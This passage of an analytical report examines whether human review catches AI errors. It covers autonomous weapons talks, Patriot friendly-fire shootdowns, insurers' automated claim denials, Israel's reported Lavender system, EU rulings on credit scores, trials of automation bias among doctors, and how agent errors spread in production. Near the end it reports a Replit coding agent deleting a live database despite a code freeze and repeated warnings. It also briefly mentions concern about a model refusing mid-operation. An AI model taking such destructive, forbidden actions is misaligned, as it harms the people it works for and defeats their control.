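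A supplier's terms of use can reserve a decision for people, but the supplier may be unable to tell whether anyone follows them. Operators outside defence should therefore also write the limit into their own rules, and agree with the supplier before deployment on what the system will do when it receives a forbidden request.

### What the UN conference agreed

Governments have tried for more than a decade to set a common limit on autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has been ratified by 128 countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The chair of a group of government experts told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November.

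Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the conference to open negotiations on rules. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed instead to take two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

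The new mandate is weak but leaves room for a treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. With that many states in favour, the obstacle is the consensus rule, which a few military powers can use to block agreement.

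The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It does not ask for a person to approve every shot, so a system that shoots down missiles could remain legal. This makes the proposal easier to defend than a rule that always requires prior approval, because some weapons have to fire before anyone could give it.

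### Defence at machine speed, and the Patriot shootdowns

If a warship's radar first picks up a missile 27 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 900 metres a second, the crew has 30 seconds to detect it, decide what to do and hit it. If eight missiles arrive together, the crew has less than four seconds for each. A captain who insisted on approving each shot would probably lose the ship, and letting a machine destroy a missile doesn't put anyone's dignity at stake.

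Opponents of the fourth view apply this argument to attacks as well. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so developers have added software that can guide the drone over the last stretch without the pilot. An army that forbade this software would lose drones and perhaps the soldiers they were protecting, while its enemy kept using it. The Pentagon has a similar worry about a model that refuses mid-operation. A rule that binds only one side may lead to deaths on that side without saving anyone on the other, which supports the case for a treaty as much as the case for the weapons.

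A machine built to shoot at missiles has to distinguish them from aircraft, which can be difficult. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the first case found that the Patriot system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The system's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification signal apparently wasn't working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly and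 trust the system, but had little training in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

In the second case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the original Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer then ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic firing mode, readying them was enough for it to fire.

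A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but didn't suit the Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, an error rate of 0.02%, it would have raised about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly half its warnings would have been about friendly aircraft.

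The crews were there to catch this kind of mistake, but they had a minute or less to do it, and most of what they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to be checking. The lawyer in *Mata*, by contrast, had time to look up the cases. Experiments on automation bias show how readily people follow automated advice even under less pressure. Adding a second person to press the button would have changed little. People had better chances to prevent the deaths earlier, when they set the criteria, chose the automatic mode and decided what to teach the crews. The directive's broad reading of the phrase makes most sense for weapons that must act in seconds, because those earlier decisions are where human judgment can still have an effect.

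### Refusals of medical cover

An insurer can take an hour to decide whether to pay for another week in a nursing home, unlike a military crew facing an incoming missile. The argument for using AI to speed up the insurer's decision therefore rests on saving money.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict in its Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of public insurance for older people. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of earlier patients. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, against his doctors' judgment, and his family paid for about a year of care until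 he died.

The families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors and that the tool had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth replies that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and carers what help a patient may need.

The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 20 of every 10,000 patients denied would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 denials might all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials overall, but very ill patients may give up a good case. The insurer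 could settle the question by having independent doctors decide a random sample of denials again without seeing the estimate.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families can seek proof from the company that software made them instead. The judge did not decide whether the families were right.

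California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. If an insurer uses an AI tool in its reviews, the tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

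The law lets an insurer's software approve a scan in a second, but only a clinician may refuse one. This follows the fourth view closely, since a patient who gets her scan has no need to hold anyone to account, and it keeps the savings from automating the many requests that should be approved. The arrangement resembles that of the bank that sends only its proposed refusals to an underwriter. However, the law covers only health plans and insurers that California regulates, and federal law prevents it from applying to many employers' own schemes and to Medicare Advantage. The Lokken family could not have relied on it even if they had lived in California. Medicare has its own rule that a suitable health professional must review a refusal on medical grounds, so the dispute over nH Predict is partly about whether that review was genuine.

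### When a person decides in name only

Some businesses have policies that reserve certain decisions for people, even where no law requires it. But a firm can satisfy such a policy by having an employee click an approve button, so the affected person can't tell from the policy whether anyone considered her case.

A doctor's sign-off can involve very little review, as it did at the insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system that compared each claim's treatment code with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the codes didn't match, a doctor signed the refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that they signed off claims in batches of fifty without opening the files.

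Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said the system was simple sorting software, not AI, that it covered about fifty low-cost tests and procedures, and that it denied nobody care because the review came after treatment. Patients could still be billed. If the list of codes was right, the refusals may have been right too, and a doctor reading each file might have changed few of them. In that case, Cigna should have defended the list as the basis for its decisions, and someone should have taken responsibility for it. Putting a doctor's name on each refusal made it look as though someone had applied medical judgment to the patient's case.

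The same complaint is more serious when it concerns a weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark men as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers got general approval to use its lists even though a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and felt that he had "zero added-value as a human".

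The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. Outsiders can't inspect the records that would show which account is right.

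If the officers' account is accurate, the check could stop an attack on a woman marked by mistake, but could hardly stop one on a man who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. Out of 1,000 people marked, about 100 would be marked by mistake, and nearly all the men among them would pass. An officer would make a decision on every strike but catch almost none of the most likely kind of error. The officer might also take the blame for a judgment he had no real chance to make, as often happens to the person nearest the harm.

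A very short review time can show that a person didn't really make the decision. Nobody, however senior, can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so an insurer whose doctors average that time per decision does not meet a duty like California's. In other cases, time alone may not settle the question, because a radiologist can see some fractures in two seconds and a clerk can stare at a screen for ten minutes without thinking.

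### When a score counts as the decision

European law offers a way to deal with decisions of this kind, based on how much the person's part in them mattered. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Lenders could easily answer that a credit agency only calculated a score and a person at the bank then decided.

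On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that only the lender, and not the agency that scores a borrower, makes a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained it in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. The German court handling her case said that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was poor.

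The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. They reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the borrower an explanation, because the agency would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank would say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling makes the agency answerable for the score when it settles the outcome.

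The ruling doesn't ban such scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person affected can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. In a 2025 case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract. The same court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that handing over a formula would not be enough.

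The same reasoning applies to American insurers, although the law does not. nH Predict's estimate was the decision in this sense if UnitedHealth's staff nearly always stopped payment on the date it gave, whatever the company calls the tool. It was advice if staff often chose a different date after reading the patient's notes.

The court left open how strongly someone must draw on a score. Measuring how often underwriters follow the score doesn't answer that question, because careful and careless underwriters can follow it equally often. To show that its underwriters decide for themselves, a bank would have to mix files with scores it knows are wrong into their work and count how many of those scores they reject.

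## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers have run much the same test on doctors, mixing wrong AI advice with right advice and observing how they respond. The results matter to any operator who relies on prior approval, because an imperfect system is tolerable if reviewers stop nearly every wrong output, but if they stop one in five, their approval mostly determines who gets blamed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that keeping a person in the loop assumes that people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

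Few of these trials report how often doctors caught the AI's errors. Most measure the accuracy of the doctors' final answers on a handful of test cases. Nearly all the trials are medical. Comparable experiments with lawyers or loan officers are hard to find, so operators in those fields have to extrapolate from medicine.

### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.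 Graders who didn't know which group the doctors were in scored the diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed.

Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so the effect on those cases must have been larger than the averages suggest. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, doctors ranked the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time when wrong advice was available.

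That 62% isn't a catch rate, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, and a doctor who never read the wrong advice can't have caught it. The trial also had no group working without AI. Correct advice presumably helped the first group, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect that help rather than harm to the second group from wrong advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

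*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial with 72 doctors. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings and colours were based on the average output of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to large.

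The doctors got both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The case-by-case warning seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three recommendations to distrust. But the errors were planted, which may make such a warning look more effective than it is. ChatGPT had not made these mistakes, so the other models had no particular reason to make them either. A case that misleads one model may well mislead the other three, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

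In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed these came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

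The inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones, roughly what would happen if they couldn't tell the two apart. They may have spotted more errors than they corrected, because some may have rejected a wrong rating and then chosen another wrong one. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, more training also appeared protective, though the sample is too small to show by how much. Sánchez cautions against applying the mammography figures to practice, because 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of any system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

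### Closer to a true catch rate

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases. The errors were ones GPT-4 made itself on these cases, rather than errors planted by the researchers. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers recorded how often each group's answers matched GPT-4's first diagnosis. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives roughly the catch rate when GPT-4 was wrong and the false override rate when it was right. The ranges arise because the researchers reported separately on cases where GPT-4's explanation was sound and cases where it wasn't.

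| What the radiologists saw | Wrong diagnoses they overrode | Correct diagnoses they overrode |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Ranked list of five | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% |

The radiologists who saw the reasoning did best overall, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. They accepted correct diagnoses more often than those who saw a bare answer, but overrode wrong ones no more often. This casts doubt on Spitzer and colleagues' own conclusion that explanations help doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. The ranked list was the most harmful format, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others.

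GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it showed its reasoning, so the 70% figure comes from 23 radiologists and four cases. Many radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis must also have replaced it with another wrong one. If they had all found the right one, the 23 radiologists would have been right about 87% of the time, but every group of radiologists did worse than GPT-4 alone, which was right 80% of the time.

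A reviewer may also agree with a wrong answer because she would have given it herself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with difficult conditions. An AI assistant displayed suggestions during some consultations and ran unseen in the background during the others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' answers with suggestions the doctors never saw.

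When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Automation bias might explain the 17-point difference, but it could also be due to chance. The doctors who saw the suggestion may have made more than two-thirds of those errors without it. Telling reviewers to be more careful won't prevent that kind of error, because the case misleads them as much as it misleads the software. The assistant did help overall, as the right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. However, the unaided doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, and one of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

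All these trials concern wrong advice. Clinicians can also miss something because the software gave no warning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* lists this error of omission as the second form of automation bias. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the same people examined the same images, the comparison is cleaner than most, but the study is small and its organisers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors. It suggests that having an AI system may make reviewers look less carefully for the problems it misses, even when their job is to catch them.

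### Trials in which the combination worked

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors seemed to gain nothing from working with a good model. Some of the same researchers then changed how doctors and the model worked together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports the results, using the same cases and scoring.

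Researchers instructed GPT-4 to assess each case, list where its assessment agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both. Of the 70 doctors, 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources and scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's assessment and the comparison. The other 27 saw the AI's assessment first and scored 85%. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Scores rose partly because fewer doctors did very badly on a case.

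This trial is good evidence that people and a model can do better together than people alone. The researchers scored the doctors' answers but didn't count how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors stopped, so the trial doesn't give a catch rate. Some of the rise in scores from 75% to 82% may have come from giving doctors a second attempt at the case. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those doctors' scores rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's work and fell in 12. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so nothing in the trial suggests that the doctors improved on its answers.

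The two assessments were also less separate than the researchers intended. In a sample of cases where the AI went first, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. When the doctor went first, this rose to 48%, apparently because the AI had adapted its list to what the doctor had typed. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one of nine general cardiologists at Stanford worked alone and another worked with AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google. Subspecialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided assessments and 13.1% of the assisted ones. Important content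 was missing from 37.4% and 17.8% respectively.

The cardiologists reported likely clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. When one of them questioned an invented finding on a heart scan, the system withdrew it. O'Sullivan and colleagues find this reassuring and write that cardiologists most often identify hallucinations, but their data can't establish that because they include only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed. The evidence that errors fell is stronger, since independent judges measured them. Even so, 14 assessments still had significant errors after a qualified person had worked on them, and the trial doesn't show how many of those errors began with AMIE.

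The strongest favourable evidence comes from routine breast screening. Sánchez summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference was small, so the trial showed only that AI support was no worse. Few other trials follow up misses this way. However, MASAI tested one image-reading system in one national programme, and the radiologists reviewed images rather than a model's prose.

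### The average over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. In October 2026 the same research group published *AutoAnalysis*, an automated version that updates itself, with 1,955 results. The gain over people alone was 0.53 and the loss against the better of the two was 0.35, although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. Newer models have not so far eliminated the loss.

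The loss from combining people with AI depends on the task and on which of them is better at it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 findings showed losses on decisions and gains on creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Prior approval is a decision task, and the AI may now be better than people at many such tasks, so both findings suggest that a human approver is less likely to help. However, the subset of studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic or bank.

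*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 analysis, objects that experiments often give people no chance to learn when the AI deserves trust. The criticism is fair, but people may not get that chance at work either. For example, a doctor who approves a wrong renewal may never hear what happened to the patient.

Part of the loss comes from people rejecting good advice. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies, people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The experts an operator would most want as reviewers may therefore catch many errors but also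 override a lot of correct advice. A trial that only plants errors can't measure how often reviewers override correct advice.

### Why reviewers miss errors

If one output in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who checks every output against the record will find 99 correct ones for every error, and each check takes time from her other work. After a few weeks she has good reason to expect the next output to be fine. Sánchez notes that vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. In the trials, between a fifth and a half of the cases typically contained an error, so participants met one often enough to stay suspicious. That probably makes catch rates higher in the trials than in routine review. However, people may take more care when a real patient could get hurt, which would raise catch rates in routine review, and none of these trials measures how the two effects balance.

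People also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped with mammograms and colonoscopies but not with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a spot flagged on an image in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to make one. Similarly, in law, it is easier to look up whether a case exists than to judge whether a brief has left out a better one. Sánchez stresses that nobody has tested the explanation directly.

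Fluent writing may hide faults. People judge each other's competence partly by how well they express themselves, and a language model writes a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one. NEJM Clinician calls this the "fluency trap". The idea is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors got the same wrong advice from what appeared to be either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. Some of what people call automation bias may be the way doctors treat confident advice from any source.

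People may also misjudge how well they understand AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment on national security, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public doing a short task with nothing at stake, so the results may not hold for officers in a command post. But they do suggest that brief training could make some reviewers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. That would fit the trial in Pakistan, although that trial couldn't test it.

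### Whether reviewers lose the skill to review

Reviewers usually recognise a wrong answer by comparing it with what they would have done. They may gradually get worse at this if they no longer do the work themselves. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. In a trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

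Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and an association with AI remained after the researchers allowed for other factors.

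Medical Economics calls deskilling among these doctors "already documented", which is more than one study of this design can support. Sánchez, whose search found no other direct evidence, lists the study's weaknesses. It was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI before its introduction may have differed from those examined without it afterwards. Detection may already have been falling, or may have varied with the season. Three months is too short to show a lasting loss. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors might have kept their skill but searched less hard on days without AI. An operator could address reduced effort by changing how the doctors work, but lost skill would need retraining.

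The worry is greater for people who never had the skill. Liu and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for trainees relying on AI before they have learned to reason through a case themselves. They describe it as a risk but don't measure it. But today's senior reviewers learned by doing the work that AI now does, and a law firm or hospital that stops giving this work to its juniors will eventually have to find reviewers elsewhere.

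### The errors left after review

The catch rate alone can't show whether review reduces errors, because reviewers also make some correct outputs wrong. A hypothetical reviewer might catch and correct 60% of wrong outputs but wrongly change 3% of correct ones. That 3% is lower than any such rate in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | 50 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs she corrects | 30 | 6 |
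| Wrong outputs she misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs she makes wrong | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Total wrong after review | 48.5 | 33.7 |

When 50 outputs are wrong, the reviewer reduces the total by one or two, which hardly justifies her salary. If the vendor improves the system so that only 10 are wrong, the same reviewer increases the number of errors to nearly 34. Her skill is unchanged, but she now has fewer errors to catch and about as many correct outputs to change wrongly.

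Review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above *f* ÷ (*f* + *c*), where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.03 ÷ 0.63, or about 4.8%. For a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, it is about 1.1%. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning caught 70% of errors and overrode about 8% of correct diagnoses, so their threshold was about 10%. In practice it was higher, because they often replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

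These sums treat all errors as equally bad, but in regulated work they seldom are. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are renewals of a blood thinner and ten have the wrong dose. The reviewer stops six of those and wrongly holds up about 30 correct renewals. If a wrong dose can cause a bleed, and a held-up renewal makes a patient who still has tablets wait another day, the review is clearly worth having. It prevents more harm than it causes as long as the errors the reviewer stops are, on average, more than about five times as serious as those she introduces.

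The same calculation can count against review. When a warship is under missile attack, a cautious officer may make a false override by holding back a necessary shot, and more people could die as a result than would have died from the mistaken shots he prevents. A false override also matters more when the reviewer changes the output than when she only delays it, because a change such as halving a correct dose creates a new clinical error.

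An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors a reviewer catches. A doctor who stops six wrong doses in ten may still miss the two that could kill someone, or may catch those two and miss only harmless ones. Dangerous errors are sometimes easier to see, as when a dose is ten times too high, and sometimes harder, as when the drug and dose look ordinary but the patient's kidneys failed last month. An operator who tests reviewers with planted errors should therefore grade the errors by severity and calculate a catch rate for each grade, because reviewers could catch 80% of all the errors and still miss the most dangerous ones.

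## How an AI error reaches production

When a reviewer misses an error, it goes into the patient's record, the bank's ledger or the court file unmarked among the correct outputs, and other people and software then rely on it. Engineers call the live systems that customers and patients depend on "production", to distinguish them from the copies they use for testing changes. The harm an error does in production depends on how far it spreads before someone notices and whether anyone can still undo its effects.

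### One wrong dose, from the letter to the patient

Suppose a hospital cuts a patient's blood-pressure medicine from 20 mg to 10 mg a day and writes to her clinic. An AI system there reads the letters and updates the medicines in each patient's record. The letter lists her medicines twice, as they were on admission and as they are now, and the system copies the old 20 mg dose from the admission list. The clinic could stop the error here by having a person check any letter that gives two doses for the same medicine.

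Twenty milligrams is a common dose, so a rule that blocks impossible doses lets the entry through. The nurse who approves the updates sees only the new entry, and she approves it along with forty others before lunch. She could have caught the error if her screen had also shown the passage the dose came from, with the words "on admission" above it.

Once the dose is in the record, it looks the same as one a doctor typed in. The clinic could store the source of each entry and mark the entry as provisional until someone confirms it with the patient. Without that, later users have no reason to doubt the dose. When the patient asks for more tablets, the renewal software compares the dose with her record. This is normally a good check, but here the record contains the error, so the wrong dose passes.

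*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems fail together, describes the same pattern among agents. When one agent's output becomes another's input, errors can spread and grow, and people struggle to detect them or trace their source. If the renewal software read the hospital's letter instead of the clinic's summary, it would have another chance to detect the reduction.

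The patient feels dizzy for two weeks before she mentions it to a pharmacist, who rings the clinic. Correcting the entry takes a minute, but the clinic then has to tell everyone who received a copy, decide whether to examine the patient, and look for other letters with the same layout. It can do all this quickly only if it has logged which letters the software read and where each result went.

### What two weeks' delay costs

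If the system handles 200 letters a day and gets 1% wrong, it makes two errors a day. If the clinic finds the fault after 14 days, it has 28 errors to trace among 2,800 outputs. Unless the errors share some visible feature, staff have to recheck every output. At five minutes each, that takes 233 hours, or nearly six weeks of one person's time.

The total time patients spend on a wrong dose grows faster than the number of cases. By the end of the fourteenth day, the first day's two errors have been in effect for 14 days, the second day's for 13, and so on, which adds up to 210 patient-days. If the clinic had found the fault after seven days, there would have been half as many cases (14) but almost three-quarters fewer patient-days (56).

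Frequent small audits are therefore valuable. An auditor who compares 20 outputs a day with the original letters, and recognises every error she sees, has an 18% chance of finding one each day and would find the first in five or six days on average. A thorough audit at the end of the month would find more errors, but by then they would have been affecting patients for weeks.

### Twenty steps at 99%

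The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to get 20 steps right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 steps, it is 37%. To get all 20 steps right 99% of the time, the agent can fail on no more than about one step in 2,000.

Real agents depart from this formula, partly because they can correct themselves. A coding agent that runs a program and sees it crash can fix the faulty line. If it fixed half its errors, its chance of getting all 20 steps right would rise from 82% to 90%. Self-correction works best when something outside the model exposes the error, such as a failed test or a rejected payment. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) recount in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, had GPT-4 evaluate its own work and found that it could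 not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones. Newer models may do better.

Failures also cluster. An agent that misreads a client's name at the second step may look up the wrong company, download the wrong accounts and draft the wrong letter. A success rate of 99% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 80% to 99% for a whole task of 20 steps. The rate is 99% if every failure comes from a bad source document that spoils all 20 steps at once, and 80% if no two failures ever fall in the same task. An operator therefore has to measure whole tasks. Failures with a shared cause are also hard to spot, because the steps are consistent with each other.

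The success rate for each step may be overstated. Software typically logs a step as successful if it returns no error message, and emailing the wrong person or deleting the wrong file doesn't return one. If 1% of steps fail visibly and another 1% fail silently, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is about 67%.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent made by Replit. On about the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that no changes were allowed, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

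The warnings were only text for the model to follow. The agent could write to the live database throughout, because Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. SaaStr says nobody could have enforced a freeze on the platform as Replit had built it.

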